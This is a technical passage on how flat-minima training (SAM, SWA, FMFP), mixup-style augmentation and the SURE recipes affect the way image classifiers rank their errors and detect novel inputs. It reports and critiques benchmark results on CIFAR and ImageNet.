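The method grew out of a pattern that Zhu and colleagues first described in 2022. They trained a ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and tracked its test accuracy and its AUROC for detecting errors. Accuracy kept rising to the end, but the AUROC fell during the last phase of training. They named this "reliable overfitting", after a similar effect in networks trained to withstand deliberately manipulated images, and also report it in other networks and datasets. Stopping training early avoids the fall in AUROC but leaves the network much less accurate.

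A network's AUROC can fall even as the network gets better for its user. Suppose a network makes 600 errors, 100 of which are near misses with confidence around 0.5. If further training corrects those 100, the remaining errors are the more confident ones, so the AUROC drops.

The flat-minima experiments, however, suggest a real problem with ordinary training. In Zhu and colleagues' 2024 tests, a ResNet110 trained normally to the end had an accuracy of 94.30% and an AURC of 9.52. Averaging the weights from the later part of training lowered accuracy slightly, to 94.10%, but improved the AURC to 5.79. So the ordinary network ranked its errors much worse than a network of about the same accuracy can.

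General growth of the logits can't explain much of the damage late in training. Temperature scaling would undo such growth, but even the best possible temperature barely changed the AUROC. The damage must come mostly from changes in how images score relative to one another.

### SAM and SWA

A large network has many settings of its weights at which the training loss is close to zero. Researchers call such a setting a flat minimum if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and a sharp minimum if they raise it steeply. Zhu and colleagues used two existing methods for finding flat minima, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and stochastic weight averaging (SWA).

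SAM minimises the worst loss in the neighbourhood of the weights w:

minimise over w: the maximum of L(w + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here L is the training loss and ρ is the radius of the neighbourhood. Finding the true maximum would take too long, so SAM assumes that the loss is roughly a straight slope nearby and moves a distance ρ directly uphill. It then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

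ε̂ = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

w ← w − η ∇L(w + ε̂)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps.

A network with a single weight might have two valleys in its loss, 50w² and 0.05 + 0.5w², where w is the distance from the bottom of each valley. Ordinary training favors the first valley because its lowest loss is 0, compared with 0.05 in the second. With ρ = 0.1, the highest loss within ρ of the bottom is 0.5 in the first valley and 0.055 in the second, so SAM favors the second.

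If the weight is 0.02 from the bottom of the narrow valley and the learning rate η is 0.01, the gradient is 2, so an ordinary step lands exactly on the bottom. SAM instead uses the gradient at 0.12, which is 12, and moves the weight to −0.10. After that, the weight alternates between 0.10 and −0.10 without settling. In the wide valley, SAM moves the weight by about 0.001 per step, and the weight stays close to the bottom.

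SWA leaves the gradient alone and keeps a running average of the weights along the training path:

w_avg ← (s × w_avg + w) / (s + 1)

where s is the number of earlier sets of weights in the average. The learning rate rises and falls in cycles so that the weights keep moving. If they wander from side to side of a wide basin, their average tends to lie nearer the middle. In the example above, the average of 0.10 and −0.10 is the bottom of the valley.

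FMFP combines the two:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch of training images.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ uphill and compute the gradient again on the same batch.
3. Return to the original weights and take a step using the second gradient.
4. Once averaging has started, add the current weights to the running average at the end of every cycle.

The final network uses the averaged weights and the MSP as its confidence score.

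On the CIFAR datasets, averaging starts at epoch 120, after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100. On Tiny ImageNet it starts at epoch 50 of 90. Zhu and colleagues describe the earlier epochs inconsistently. Their pseudo-code uses SAM from the first step, but their description of the experiments starts FMFP from an ordinary network's weights at epoch 120. Every SAM step needs two gradients, so over 200 epochs, using SAM throughout would roughly double the computation, while using it for only the last 80 epochs would add about 40%.

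### The argument for flatness

Zhu and colleagues argue informally that a small change in the weights makes a correct answer wrong only if it pushes the probability of the true class below that of another class. This is harder when the margin between the predicted class and the next most probable class is larger. At a flat minimum, small weight changes should rarely make correct answers wrong. The researchers therefore conjecture that flat minima leave a wider gap in confidence between correct answers and errors.

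Error detection also requires errors to lose confidence, which this argument doesn't explain. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99 also has a large margin and survives small changes to the weights, so stable predictions could just as well be confident errors. For an explanation, Zhu and colleagues cite theoretical work that links flat minima to features less affected by irrelevant details of an image, but they don't test that link themselves.

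Their 2024 paper adds a formal argument from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how badly a trained model can do on new data. The theory considers the average loss of many noisy copies of the network. Let v be random noise added to the weights, L the expected loss on new images and L̂ the loss on the n training images. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training images,

E[L(w + v)] ≤ L̂(w) + ( E[L̂(w + v)] − L̂(w) ) + 4 √( (1/(2α²) + ln(2n/δ)) / n )

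The noise follows a bell curve with the same spread, α‖w‖, for every weight. The middle term is the average rise in training loss when noise disturbs the weights, which is a measure of flatness. The last term is constant for a given α. A flatter minimum with the same training loss therefore has a lower bound on its loss on new images. (The paper prints 1/(2α) in the last term, but the divergence between the two bell curves involved works out to 1/(2α²).)

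Zhu and colleagues conclude that flat minima give a more "Bayes-like" classifier, meaning one whose probabilities are closer to the true ones. The ideal rejection rules described earlier, for errors and for novel inputs, should then both work better.

The bound is far too loose to guarantee anything for these networks. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the last term falls below 1 only if α is above about 0.013. The WideResNet has about 36 million weights, so the noise vector would then be more than seventy times as long as the weight vector, and no network would still work. With realistic noise, the last term alone exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate, so the bound does not rule out a flat minimum being worse than a sharp one. The derivation also ties the spread of the prior to the length of the trained weight vector, but the prior should be fixed before training, so the derivation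 needs a further correction.

Even a tight bound on the loss would not show how well a classifier ranks its errors. The same paper splits the expected loss into three parts: a calibration part, a part for inputs that share a score but differ in their true chance of being right, and a part that no classifier can remove. Ranking depends mainly on the second part. Temperature scaling can lower the total by reducing only the calibration part, with almost no change in the ranking, and a bound on the total doesn't distinguish between the parts.

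The bound covers only new images from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't apply to novel inputs. Accurate class probabilities wouldn't be enough to detect novel inputs either. In the earlier example of two classes on a line, the true class probabilities give near-total confidence to an input far outside both classes.

A more basic problem with flatness as an explanation is that sharpness can change while a network's outputs stay the same. In a simple network with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, one can multiply all the weights and offsets of one layer by ten and divide the weights of the next layer by ten without changing any output or the ranking of errors. But a change of fixed size in the smaller weights now has ten times the effect, so the minimum looks sharper. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*,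 acknowledge that networks can generalise well at any level of sharpness, if sharpness means the sum or the maximum of the loss's curvatures. They propose a different measure, a soft version of the rank of the matrix of second derivatives, which roughly counts the directions in which the loss curves noticeably. They show that it captures the expected gap between training and test loss if the network is calibrated and some further conditions hold. This result concerns the size of the loss, so it leaves open whether flatness, even properly measured, improves the ranking of errors.

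### Detecting errors with FMFP

Experiments support training for flat minima much more strongly than theory does. The table gives Zhu and colleagues' 2024 results, with arrows pointing from ordinary training results to FMFP results. Each figure is an average over three runs, and AURC and excess AURC are multiplied by 1,000.

| Dataset and network | Errors: FPR95 | AURC | Excess AURC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
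| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 43.33 → 39.37 | 9.52 → 5.33 | 7.87 → 3.71 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 30.15 → 25.20 | 4.76 → 2.28 | 3.91 → 1.67 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 38.64 → 30.35 | 5.66 → 4.09 | 4.27 → 2.87 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 65.65 → 61.49 | 89.05 → 67.08 | 49.71 → 34.55 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 56.64 → 56.25 | 46.84 → 36.99 | 27.01 → 20.05 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 62.79 → 61.43 | 66.11 → 53.17 | 37.25 → 28.93 |

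On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 90.13 to 94.07 on ResNet110 and from 93.14 to 95.71 on the WideResNet. On CIFAR-100 it rose by 1.4 to 2.5 points. FPR95 hardly changed on the CIFAR-100 WideResNet and DenseNet, so the least confident correct answers there still overlap in confidence with many errors.

The calibration error of ResNet110 also fell, from 3.8% to 0.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 15.0% to 2.3% on CIFAR-100. Label smoothing lowers the confidence of both correct answers and errors, but in the histograms for FMFP, errors move to lower confidence while correct answers stay roughly where they were.

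FMFP had a lower AURC than OpenMix on all six combinations, though on two of them (the CIFAR-10 WideResNet and the CIFAR-100 DenseNet) the difference is well within the variation between runs. OpenMix can have the lower FPR95. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, FMFP makes about 345 errors on the 10,000 test images, and 87 of them pass the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, compared with 63 errors for OpenMix. The AURC weights confident errors heavily, so FMFP probably removes more errors from the top of the confidence ranking, while OpenMix removes more near the 95% threshold. A user could also combine the two methods, since OpenMix changes the training images and FMFP changes the weight updates.

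The 2022 experiments gave similar results with a different training schedule and a tenth of the training images held back. They also included a ConvMixer, whose AUROC rose from 92.02 to 94.75 on CIFAR-10 and from 86.28 to 88.04 on CIFAR-100. The gains on Tiny ImageNet were smaller. AUROC rose from 86.49 to 86.86 with a ResNet-18, which is hardly more than the variation between runs, and from 86.22 to 87.71 with a ResNet-50. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small images.

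Zhu and colleagues also compared FMFP with ConfidNet, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles on a VGG-16, an older convolutional network. FMFP had the highest AUROC on CIFAR-10, 93.56, compared with 92.15 for deep ensembles and 92.05 for ConfidNet. But they copied the competitors' figures from other papers. On CIFAR-100, the published AURC figures imply an accuracy of about 67% for the ordinary network and 74% for FMFP. That gap is about twice the largest accuracy gain in their own like-for-like tests, so the training probably differed in other ways too.

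#### Corrupted images and rare classes

FMFP also helped on the corrupted CIFAR images that Zhu and colleagues used to test OpenMix. On average, AUROC for detecting errors rose by 3.9 to 5.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.0 to 3.4 points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet, it rose from 83.3 to 88.1, while OpenMix reached 90.4.

They also tested training sets in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. Adding FMFP to each of three existing methods for training on such unbalanced data raised AUROC by 1.7 to 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 1.6 points on CIFAR-100. It also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.4 to 3.3 points. CRL, which does well on balanced data, gave no consistent gain on these unbalanced sets. Zhu and colleagues suggest that networks learn rare classes poorly and give them low confidence even when the answer is right, which makes these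 correct answers look like errors.

### Flatness, averaging or accuracy

FMFP raised accuracy on all six combinations, by 0.1 to 2.3 points, so part of the lower AURC comes from making fewer errors. The gap between AURC and excess AURC depends only on accuracy, and by that measure higher accuracy accounts for 1% to 11% of the improvement on CIFAR-10 and about a third on CIFAR-100. These shares are rough, because excess AURC also tends to shrink when there are fewer errors to rank. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet110, though, excess AURC fell by 30% while the number of errors fell by only 9%.

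Results for the separate ingredients, all with ResNet110, help to show what else contributes. Besides SAM, SWA and FMFP, the table includes two simpler ways of averaging the weights from after epoch 100 of ordinary training. The uniform average uses all of these weights, and the greedy average selects among them for accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 excess AURC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 excess AURC |
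| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.30 | 90.13 | 7.87 | 73.30 | 84.91 | 49.71 |
| SAM | 94.78 | 94.15 | 3.54 | 75.19 | 86.08 | 40.39 |
| SWA | 94.10 | 93.77 | 4.02 | 75.61 | 86.72 | 36.51 |
| Uniform average | 94.52 | 93.65 | 3.92 | 75.39 | 86.74 | 37.18 |
| Greedy average | 94.68 | 93.14 | 4.15 | 75.44 | 86.62 | 37.54 |
| FMFP | 94.36 | 94.07 | 3.71 | 75.60 | 87.38 | 34.55 |

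On CIFAR-10, SWA lost 0.2 points of accuracy but still halved the excess AURC, so the better ranking there can't come from higher accuracy. The greedy average was more accurate than the uniform one but ranked errors slightly worse. Zhu and colleagues think this suggests that selecting for accuracy brings back some of the reliable overfitting, though on CIFAR-100 the two averages are too close to tell apart.

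Each component of FMFP gives most of the gain by itself. On CIFAR-10, SAM alone did as well as FMFP, and a plain average of ordinary checkpoints came close. The full combination is visibly better only on CIFAR-100. If the weights from an ordinary training run are already saved, averaging them takes by far the least extra compute.

SAM and SWA work by quite different means and have similar effects, which is some evidence that flatness is the cause. But Zhu and colleagues don't report how flat their trained networks are, so they can't show that the flatter ones rank errors better. Averaging weights also resembles averaging the predictions of several networks. If the checkpoints' predictions for an image differ, their average is likely to be less confident, and such images are more often misclassified. That would explain the result for SWA without flatness, but not the result for SAM, which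 doesn't average weights. A more direct test would compare the sharpness and the excess AURC of many networks with the same accuracy, using a measure of sharpness that doesn't change when the layers are rescaled.

### Novel inputs

FMFP trains only on ID images, so its developers don't have to guess what novel inputs will look like. It therefore avoids the sensitivity to the choice of outliers that Kim and colleagues found in outlier exposure. Zhu and colleagues tested OOD detection on the same six sets of novel images as before. The table gives the average AUROC with the MSP and the energy score, and arrows again point from ordinary training to FMFP.

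| Dataset and network | MSP | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 89.85 → 93.83 | 91.15 → 95.75 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 92.32 → 96.22 | 93.58 → 98.08 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 91.55 → 94.88 | 93.45 → 96.99 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 74.21 → 72.92 | 76.43 → 80.22 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 77.96 → 81.54 | 79.89 → 88.46 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 76.79 → 71.30 | 80.87 → 79.81 |

With the MSP, OOD detection improved on all three CIFAR-10 networks but got worse on two of the three CIFAR-100 networks, falling by 5.5 points on the DenseNet. Zhu and colleagues describe the results as state of the art and don't discuss the drops. With the energy score, FMFP beats the other methods in their comparison on four of the six combinations of dataset and network, but LogitNorm is better on the CIFAR-100 ResNet110 and DenseNet. The comparison leaves out outlier exposure, which scored higher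 on CIFAR-10 in their earlier paper.

Part of the drops may come from misclassified ID images, because FMFP lowers their confidence and an OOD test counts them as inputs to accept. This hardly matters on CIFAR-10, where only about one test image in twenty is misclassified, but on CIFAR-100 ResNet110 misclassifies about one in four. If FMFP lowered the AUROC between errors and novel images by five points there and changed nothing else, the overall AUROC would fall by about 1.3 points, which is the whole observed drop. For the DenseNet, the AUROC between errors and novel images would have to fall by about 26 points, so something else must also contribute. Splitting the test into correct, misclassified and novel inputs, as Cen and colleagues did for outlier exposure, would show how much of the drops comes from misclassified images.

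A user can get more out of one FMFP network by using the MSP to detect errors and the energy score to detect novel inputs. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, the energy score lowers the FPR95 for novel inputs from 26.8% to 10.4%, and the MSP still ranks errors with an AUROC of 95.71. If each score's threshold accepts 95% of the inputs it should accept, using both scores rejects more good inputs than using either alone, up to about 10%.

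Outlier exposure is still far better on plainly novel images, with an FPR95 of 3.5% on the same network. With the MSP alone, FMFP lets through about 90 fewer errors per 10,000 known images than outlier exposure, but each novel image is 23 percentage points more likely to get through. FMFP is therefore the better choice when novel inputs make up less than about 4% of the total. OpenMix does better than FMFP on both measures on this network. The results on the six test sets don't show whether FMFP helps with near-OOD inputs. Later methods combine flat-minima training with other techniques. For instance, Li and colleagues' SURE+ includes a variant of SAM and a moving average of the weights.

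## Mixup, RegMixup and CutMix

Mixup, RegMixup and CutMix train a classifier on combinations of two training images. They resemble OpenMix, but both images come from the known classes, so they need no outliers. All three usually raise accuracy, so many training recipes include them. They improve the ranking of errors in some cases and worsen it in others, and comparing accuracies doesn't show this.

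### The three losses

Mixup takes an image x of class y and an image x′ of class y′ and trains the network only on their blend:

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)x′

loss = −λ log p_y(x̃) − (1 − λ) log p_y′(x̃)

The weight λ is drawn from Beta(α, α), usually with α at 1 or below. With α = 1, λ is uniform between 0 and 1, so only about one blend in ten gives a single image more than 95% of the weight.

CutMix uses the same loss but pastes a rectangle of one image into the other:

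x̃ = M · x + (1 − M) · x′

The mask M is 0 inside a randomly placed rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and λ is the share of pixels that come from x. If a 16 × 16 patch from a horse photograph replaces part of a 32 × 32 dog photograph, the label is 75% dog and 25% horse.

RegMixup keeps the ordinary loss on the unmixed image and adds the mixup loss to it:

loss = −log p_y(x) − λ log p_y(x̃) − (1 − λ) log p_y′(x̃)

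It uses α = 10, as OpenMix does, so almost every blend visibly contains two pictures.

### Effect on confidence

Like OpenMix, mixup penalises high confidence on blended images. But it rarely trains the classifier on clean images, so the lower confidence carries over to clean test images.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways. Calibration error was 3.6% with ordinary training, 20.4% with mixup and 18.8% with CutMix. The mixup network classified 77.6% of test images correctly, so if its calibration error is all underconfidence, as its narrower range of logits suggests, its average MSP was about 57%. RegMixup had a calibration error of 2.9%, presumably because its clean loss still rewards high confidence on unmixed images.

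Uniformly low confidence wouldn't hurt the ranking of errors, but mixup also seems to contain a form of label smoothing, which does hurt it. When λ is 0.9, the second photograph contributes only a tenth of each pixel, and the network may not be able to tell what it shows. With ten equally common classes, the network's best prediction is then 0.91 for the main class and 0.01 for each of the others, which is the target that label smoothing sets at a strength of 0.1. CutMix can have the same effect when a patch pasted from a horse photograph shows only grass, because the label still includes "horse" in proportion to the patch's area. RegMixup mostly avoids this because it blends images strongly and also trains on clean images with their ordinary labels. This explanation is plausible but untested.

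### Accuracy gains and ranking losses

Zhu and colleagues tested mixup and RegMixup with the same three networks they had used for outlier exposure and OpenMix. Each cell gives the results for ordinary training, mixup and RegMixup, in that order. All results use the MSP as the confidence score.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Errors: AUROC | Errors: FPR95 | AURC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
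| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 94.30 / 94.69 / 95.10 | 90.13 / 86.21 / 89.40 | 43.33 / 40.71 / 50.91 | 9.52 / 16.27 / 7.88 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 95.91 / 96.71 / 97.10 | 93.14 / 90.79 / 92.31 | 30.15 / 29.68 / 37.48 | 4.76 / 5.30 / 3.36 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 94.78 / 94.92 / 95.50 | 93.14 / 89.87 / 92.02 | 38.64 / 37.21 / 41.50 | 5.66 / 9.55 / 5.20 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 73.30 / 75.08 / 76.15 | 84.91 / 84.60 / 84.80 | 65.65 / 64.95 / 64.75 | 89.05 / 87.39 / 75.76 |
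| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 80.76 / 82.51 / 82.50 | 88.50 / 87.61 / 88.33 | 56.64 / 56.05 / 56.44 | 46.84 / 46.91 / 40.36 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 76.96 / 77.82 / 78.68 | 86.20 / 86.09 / 87.14 | 62.79 / 63.94 / 63.98 | 66.11 / 63.76 / 55.81 |

Accuracy rose in every case. But on CIFAR-10, mixup lowered the AUROC for detecting errors by 2 to 4 points, although the WideResNet figure varied a lot between runs. FPR95 improved slightly there. Label smoothing showed a similar pattern, with most of the damage among the most confident predictions.

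This damage raises the AURC. An error a fraction r of the way down the confidence ranking adds about log(1/r)/n to the AURC, where n is the number of inputs. The AURC is therefore about the error rate multiplied by the average of log(1/r) over all errors. That average would be 1 if the ranking were random. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, it was 0.17 with ordinary training and 0.31 with mixup, so the average error added almost twice as much to the AURC. The mixup model made 39 fewer errors on the 10,000 test images, but its AURC was still 71% higher.

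Mixup's harm to the confidence ranking is easier to miss on CIFAR-100, where it raised the WideResNet's accuracy from 80.76% to 82.51%. The network made about 175 fewer errors, but its AURC stayed the same because the remaining errors ranked higher in confidence.

RegMixup lowered the AURC on all six combinations. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of the reduction came from fewer errors, since the average weight of an error hardly changed (0.17 and 0.16 for ResNet110). However, the AUROC for that network fell from 90.13 to 89.40, and its FPR95 rose from 43.33% to 50.91%.

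RegMixup can raise FPR95 and still produce a network that is better for its user. With ordinary training, ResNet110 made 570 errors, and about 247 of them passed the threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers. With RegMixup it made 490 errors, of which about 249 passed. The 80 errors it avoided were, in effect, ones the threshold would have rejected anyway. FPR95 rises because about the same number of accepted errors is now a larger share of all errors. Among the accepted answers, the user gets about 76 more correct ones and 2 more wrong ones.

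A similar calculation shows that corrected errors alone can explain RegMixup's drop in AUROC but not mixup's. If each method only corrected the least confident errors and left their scores unchanged, RegMixup's 80 corrections would lower AUROC from 90.1 to about 88, which is below the observed 89.4. Mixup's 39 corrections would lower it only to about 89, but it fell to 86.2, so mixup must also have changed the ranking of the remaining answers.

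Zhu and colleagues also plotted accuracy on the accepted inputs against the share of inputs rejected. Mixup and RegMixup are more accurate than ordinary training when the system accepts every input, but their curves cross the curve for ordinary training, so they must be less accurate once the system rejects enough inputs. A user who keeps only the most confident answers may therefore be better off with ordinary training.

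The RegMixup results suggest that OpenMix's accuracy gain doesn't depend on outliers, a question the OpenMix ablation left open. RegMixup's accuracy is within 0.4 points of OpenMix's on all six combinations. But OpenMix has the higher AUROC on all six, by 1.6 to 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.3 to 1.0 on CIFAR-100, so the outliers and their reject class seem to improve the ranking itself.

### Tests that include novel inputs

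Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with each method. The table gives the AURC on ID images, the AUROC for OOD detection, and the DS-AURC, which also counts accepted novel images as errors. All figures are averages over three runs and use only the MSP. Where two figures appear together, the first is for near-OOD inputs and the second is for far-OOD inputs.

| Training | Accuracy | AURC, errors only | OOD AUROC | DS-AURC |
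| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 77.32 | 61.64 | 80.82 / 79.31 | 202.38 / 367.56 |
| Mixup | 78.47 | 57.15 | 80.54 / 79.25 | 199.15 / 357.54 |
| RegMixup | 79.35 | 51.71 | 81.11 / 76.69 | 184.32 / 398.83 |
| CutMix | 77.81 | 68.68 | 77.66 / 76.49 | 257.72 / 426.99 |

Mixup improved the DS-AURC by 2% on the near-OOD test and 3% on the far-OOD test. RegMixup was 9% better on the near-OOD test but 9% worse on the far-OOD test, because it made fewer errors but detected far-OOD inputs less well. The far-OOD test evidently contains many more novel images, since ordinary training has a DS-AURC of 368 there and 202 on the near-OOD test, with almost the same AUROC. Whether RegMixup looks like an improvement therefore depends on the balance between known and novel images in the test.

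CutMix did worst on both tests. It was 27% worse than ordinary training on near-OOD inputs and 16% worse on far-OOD inputs, even though it was half a point more accurate. Its AURC on errors was 11% higher, but that increase is uncertain by itself because the AURC varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.

#### The MNIST example

Li and colleagues nevertheless open their paper with an example in which CutMix is better at OOD detection. They compared ordinary training with CutMix on CIFAR-100 and used the handwritten digits of MNIST as the novel data. They measured OOD detection with KLM, a score that compares all the class probabilities for an image with a typical set of probabilities for each class. CutMix detected the digits better, but it had a worse AURC on the CIFAR-100 images when the MSP ranked its answers. (The text credits CutMix with slightly higher accuracy, as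 the table does, but the caption of the figure has ordinary training ahead on both ID measures.)

A conflict like this is possible because KLM depends on the whole pattern of probabilities, while the MSP depends only on the largest one. CutMix could push the MSPs of correct and wrong answers closer together while leaving the typical pattern for each class easy to distinguish from the network's output on digits.

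Ordinary training had the better DS-AURC with the two scores combined. It also had the better F1 score at most pairs of thresholds, so its advantage didn't depend on choosing one particular pair.

The example covers only one set of novel images and one OOD score. On average, as the table shows, CutMix with the MSP was worse than ordinary training at detecting novel inputs, so it was worse on both tasks. CutMix did better than ordinary training on far-OOD inputs when a second score, KNN, was added. KNN measures how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest training images. Adding it lowered the far-OOD DS-AURC of the CutMix network from 427 to 312, but that of the ordinary network only from 368 to 335. CutMix therefore seems to harm the output probabilities more than the features used to compute them. On near-OOD inputs, CutMix remained worse than ordinary training even with KNN,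 with a DS-AURC of 217 compared with 197.

Choosing the best of the eight added scores for each network narrows the differences on far-OOD inputs. The DS-AURC is then 313 for ordinary training, 308 for mixup, 312 for CutMix and 340 for RegMixup. RegMixup still leads on near-OOD inputs, with 183 against 197 for ordinary training. These figures are optimistic because the best score was chosen using the test data.

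### Fine-tuning a large pretrained network

The CIFAR networks were trained from scratch on 50,000 small images. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned DINOv3, a large vision transformer pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, for 20 epochs on ImageNet at a very low learning rate. The table again uses the MSP and adds AugMix, which mixes an image with distorted copies of itself and keeps its label.

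| Fine-tuning | Accuracy | AURC, errors only | OOD AUROC | DS-AURC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 86.89 | 28.28 | 81.69 / 90.63 | 168.33 / 48.07 |
| Mixup | 87.01 | 29.91 | 80.54 / 89.44 | 172.58 / 53.46 |
| RegMixup | 87.07 | 28.26 | 80.54 / 88.91 | 169.43 / 52.81 |
| CutMix | 87.12 | 27.93 | 80.33 / 89.07 | 169.78 / 51.94 |
| AugMix | 87.72 | 25.84 | 81.77 / 91.04 | 163.74 / 44.63 |

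On ImageNet, Mixup, RegMixup and CutMix raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points and made OOD detection slightly worse. RegMixup had a clear advantage on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet its DS-AURC was less than 1% worse than that of ordinary fine-tuning on near-OOD inputs and 10% worse on far-OOD ones. The paper doesn't report variation between runs for ImageNet, so the near-OOD difference could easily be chance. The far-OOD differences are less likely to be chance, because all three methods did worse, by 8% to 11%.

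AugMix improved every figure in the table, which would fit the idea that the harm comes from mixing labels rather than altering images. On CIFAR-100, however, its DS-AURC was 5% worse than with ordinary training on near-OOD inputs and 7% better on far-OOD inputs.

Changing the detection score can also reverse the ranking of the training methods. With ReAct, which cuts off unusually large values in the network's features before computing an energy score, RegMixup did better than ordinary fine-tuning on near-OOD inputs (140.66 vs. 146.42, lower is better). Ordinary fine-tuning was still slightly better on far-OOD inputs (39.29 vs. 40.84).

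### Accuracy and OOD detection in 56 networks

Many researchers have assumed that a more accurate classifier also detects novel inputs better. Earlier studies often found this correlation, but they compared networks of different designs and sizes, so a larger network could have been better at both for reasons unrelated to its training. Krumpl and colleagues isolated the effect of training by fixing the design and the ID dataset. They tested their 56 ResNet-50s with 21 OOD scores on eight sets of novel images, ranging from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and artificial test patterns.

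OOD detection improved with accuracy among networks up to the ordinary network's accuracy of 76.19%, with a rank correlation of 0.38 (1 would mean that the two always rise together). Above that accuracy the correlation was −0.08, and over all networks it was 0.04. Most of the less accurate networks had undergone adversarial training, which uses deliberately manipulated images and lowers accuracy more when the manipulation is stronger. The correlation among the less accurate networks may therefore reflect the strength of that training more than accuracy itself.

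The correlation of −0.08 is too weak to show that higher accuracy harms OOD detection. The results for individual networks are more informative. The table gives FPR95 for novel inputs, averaged over all scores and test sets.

| Training | Accuracy | FPR95, novel inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.19 | 42.05 |
| RegMixup | 76.69 | 45.87 |
| AutoAugment | 77.52 | 40.22 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 52.89 |
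| AugMix | 77.63 | 40.78 |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.18 | 46.45 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 58.89 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 62.90 |

AutoAugment, mixup and AugMix are within 0.11 points of each other in accuracy, but their FPR95 ranges from 40% to 53%. AutoAugment applies changes such as rotations and colour shifts without changing the label. TorchVision 2, a standard modern recipe that includes mixup, CutMix and label smoothing, produced the most accurate of the 56 networks but one of the worst at OOD detection. Keeping labels unchanged doesn't guarantee good OOD detection, since PixMix, which mixes photographs with patterned images and keeps the photographs' labels, also did worse than ordinary training.

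Krumpl and colleagues examined four of these networks to find a cause. Compared with ordinary training, mixup made the features less varied and confined them to fewer directions. The effect was stronger with CutMix and strongest with TorchVision 2. The largest logits of ID and novel images also overlapped more. With the largest logit as the score, FPR95 was 31% for ordinary training, 58% for mixup, 71% for CutMix and 78% for TorchVision 2. ReAct's FPR95 rose even more, from 17% to 89%, because ReAct relies on novel images producing unusually large feature values, and these recipes remove that pattern. Scores based on distances between features, such as KNN, deteriorated less, as they did for CutMix in the CIFAR-100 tests.

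The best OOD score therefore depends on how the network was trained. The pairing of recipe and score accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the recipe alone and 7% for the score alone. These results come from one network design, with one network trained per recipe, although a smaller check with vision transformers agreed with the main findings.

The same experiments tested whether OOD scores merely pick out misclassified images, and showed that a score can detect novel images well without detecting errors. Averaged over all the networks, the MSP separated correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 84.8 and from novel images with 90.7, but it separated errors from novel images with only 67.7. GRAM, a score that compares patterns of activity across the network's layers with those seen in training, had an AUROC of 89.7 for separating novel images from either correct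 answers or errors. For separating correct answers from errors, its AUROC was 50.0, which is chance.

For most networks, novel images were easier to separate from correct answers than from errors. For the mixup and CutMix networks, the two separations were about equally easy with every score. This would be expected if these networks gave similar scores to their correct answers and their errors, so mixup may worsen the ranking of correct answers above errors on ImageNet, as it did on CIFAR-10.

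## The combined recipes SURE and SURE+

RegMixup changes the training images and flat-minima training changes the weight updates, so a developer can use both. *SURE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines them with a different last layer and a loss that ranks training images by difficulty. In most of the paper's tests, the combined network ranked its errors better than networks trained with any one part. Li and colleagues, who introduced the DS-AURC, later tested SURE on novel inputs. On CIFAR-100, it detected them less well than ordinary training. Their revised recipe, SURE+, beat ordinary training at detecting both novel inputs and errors.

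The loss in SURE has three terms:

loss = cross-entropy on clean images + λ_mix × mixup loss on strongly blended images + λ_crl × correctness ranking loss

The first two terms form the RegMixup loss. The network trains for 200 epochs with SAM, and weight averaging (SWA) starts at epoch 120, as in FMFP.

### The correctness ranking loss

Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020) proposed the correctness ranking loss (CRL), which appeared earlier as a competitor of OpenMix, in *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*. By the end of training, a network usually classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so few errors are left to learn from. Moon and colleagues therefore count how often the network classifies each image correctly throughout training. In CIFAR-10, images that are often classified correctly tend to show a complete object against a clear background, while those that rarely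 are tend to show part of an object or several unrelated things. Moon and colleagues use the fraction of correct classifications as a rough stand-in for the probability of being right, though they note that it isn't a proper estimate because successive epochs aren't independent.

Let c be the share of past checks in which the network classified an image correctly, and κ its confidence in its current answer, here the MSP. For two images with c_i > c_j, the loss is

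loss(i, j) = max(0, (c_i − c_j) − (κ_i − κ_j))

and it is zero if the two records are equal.

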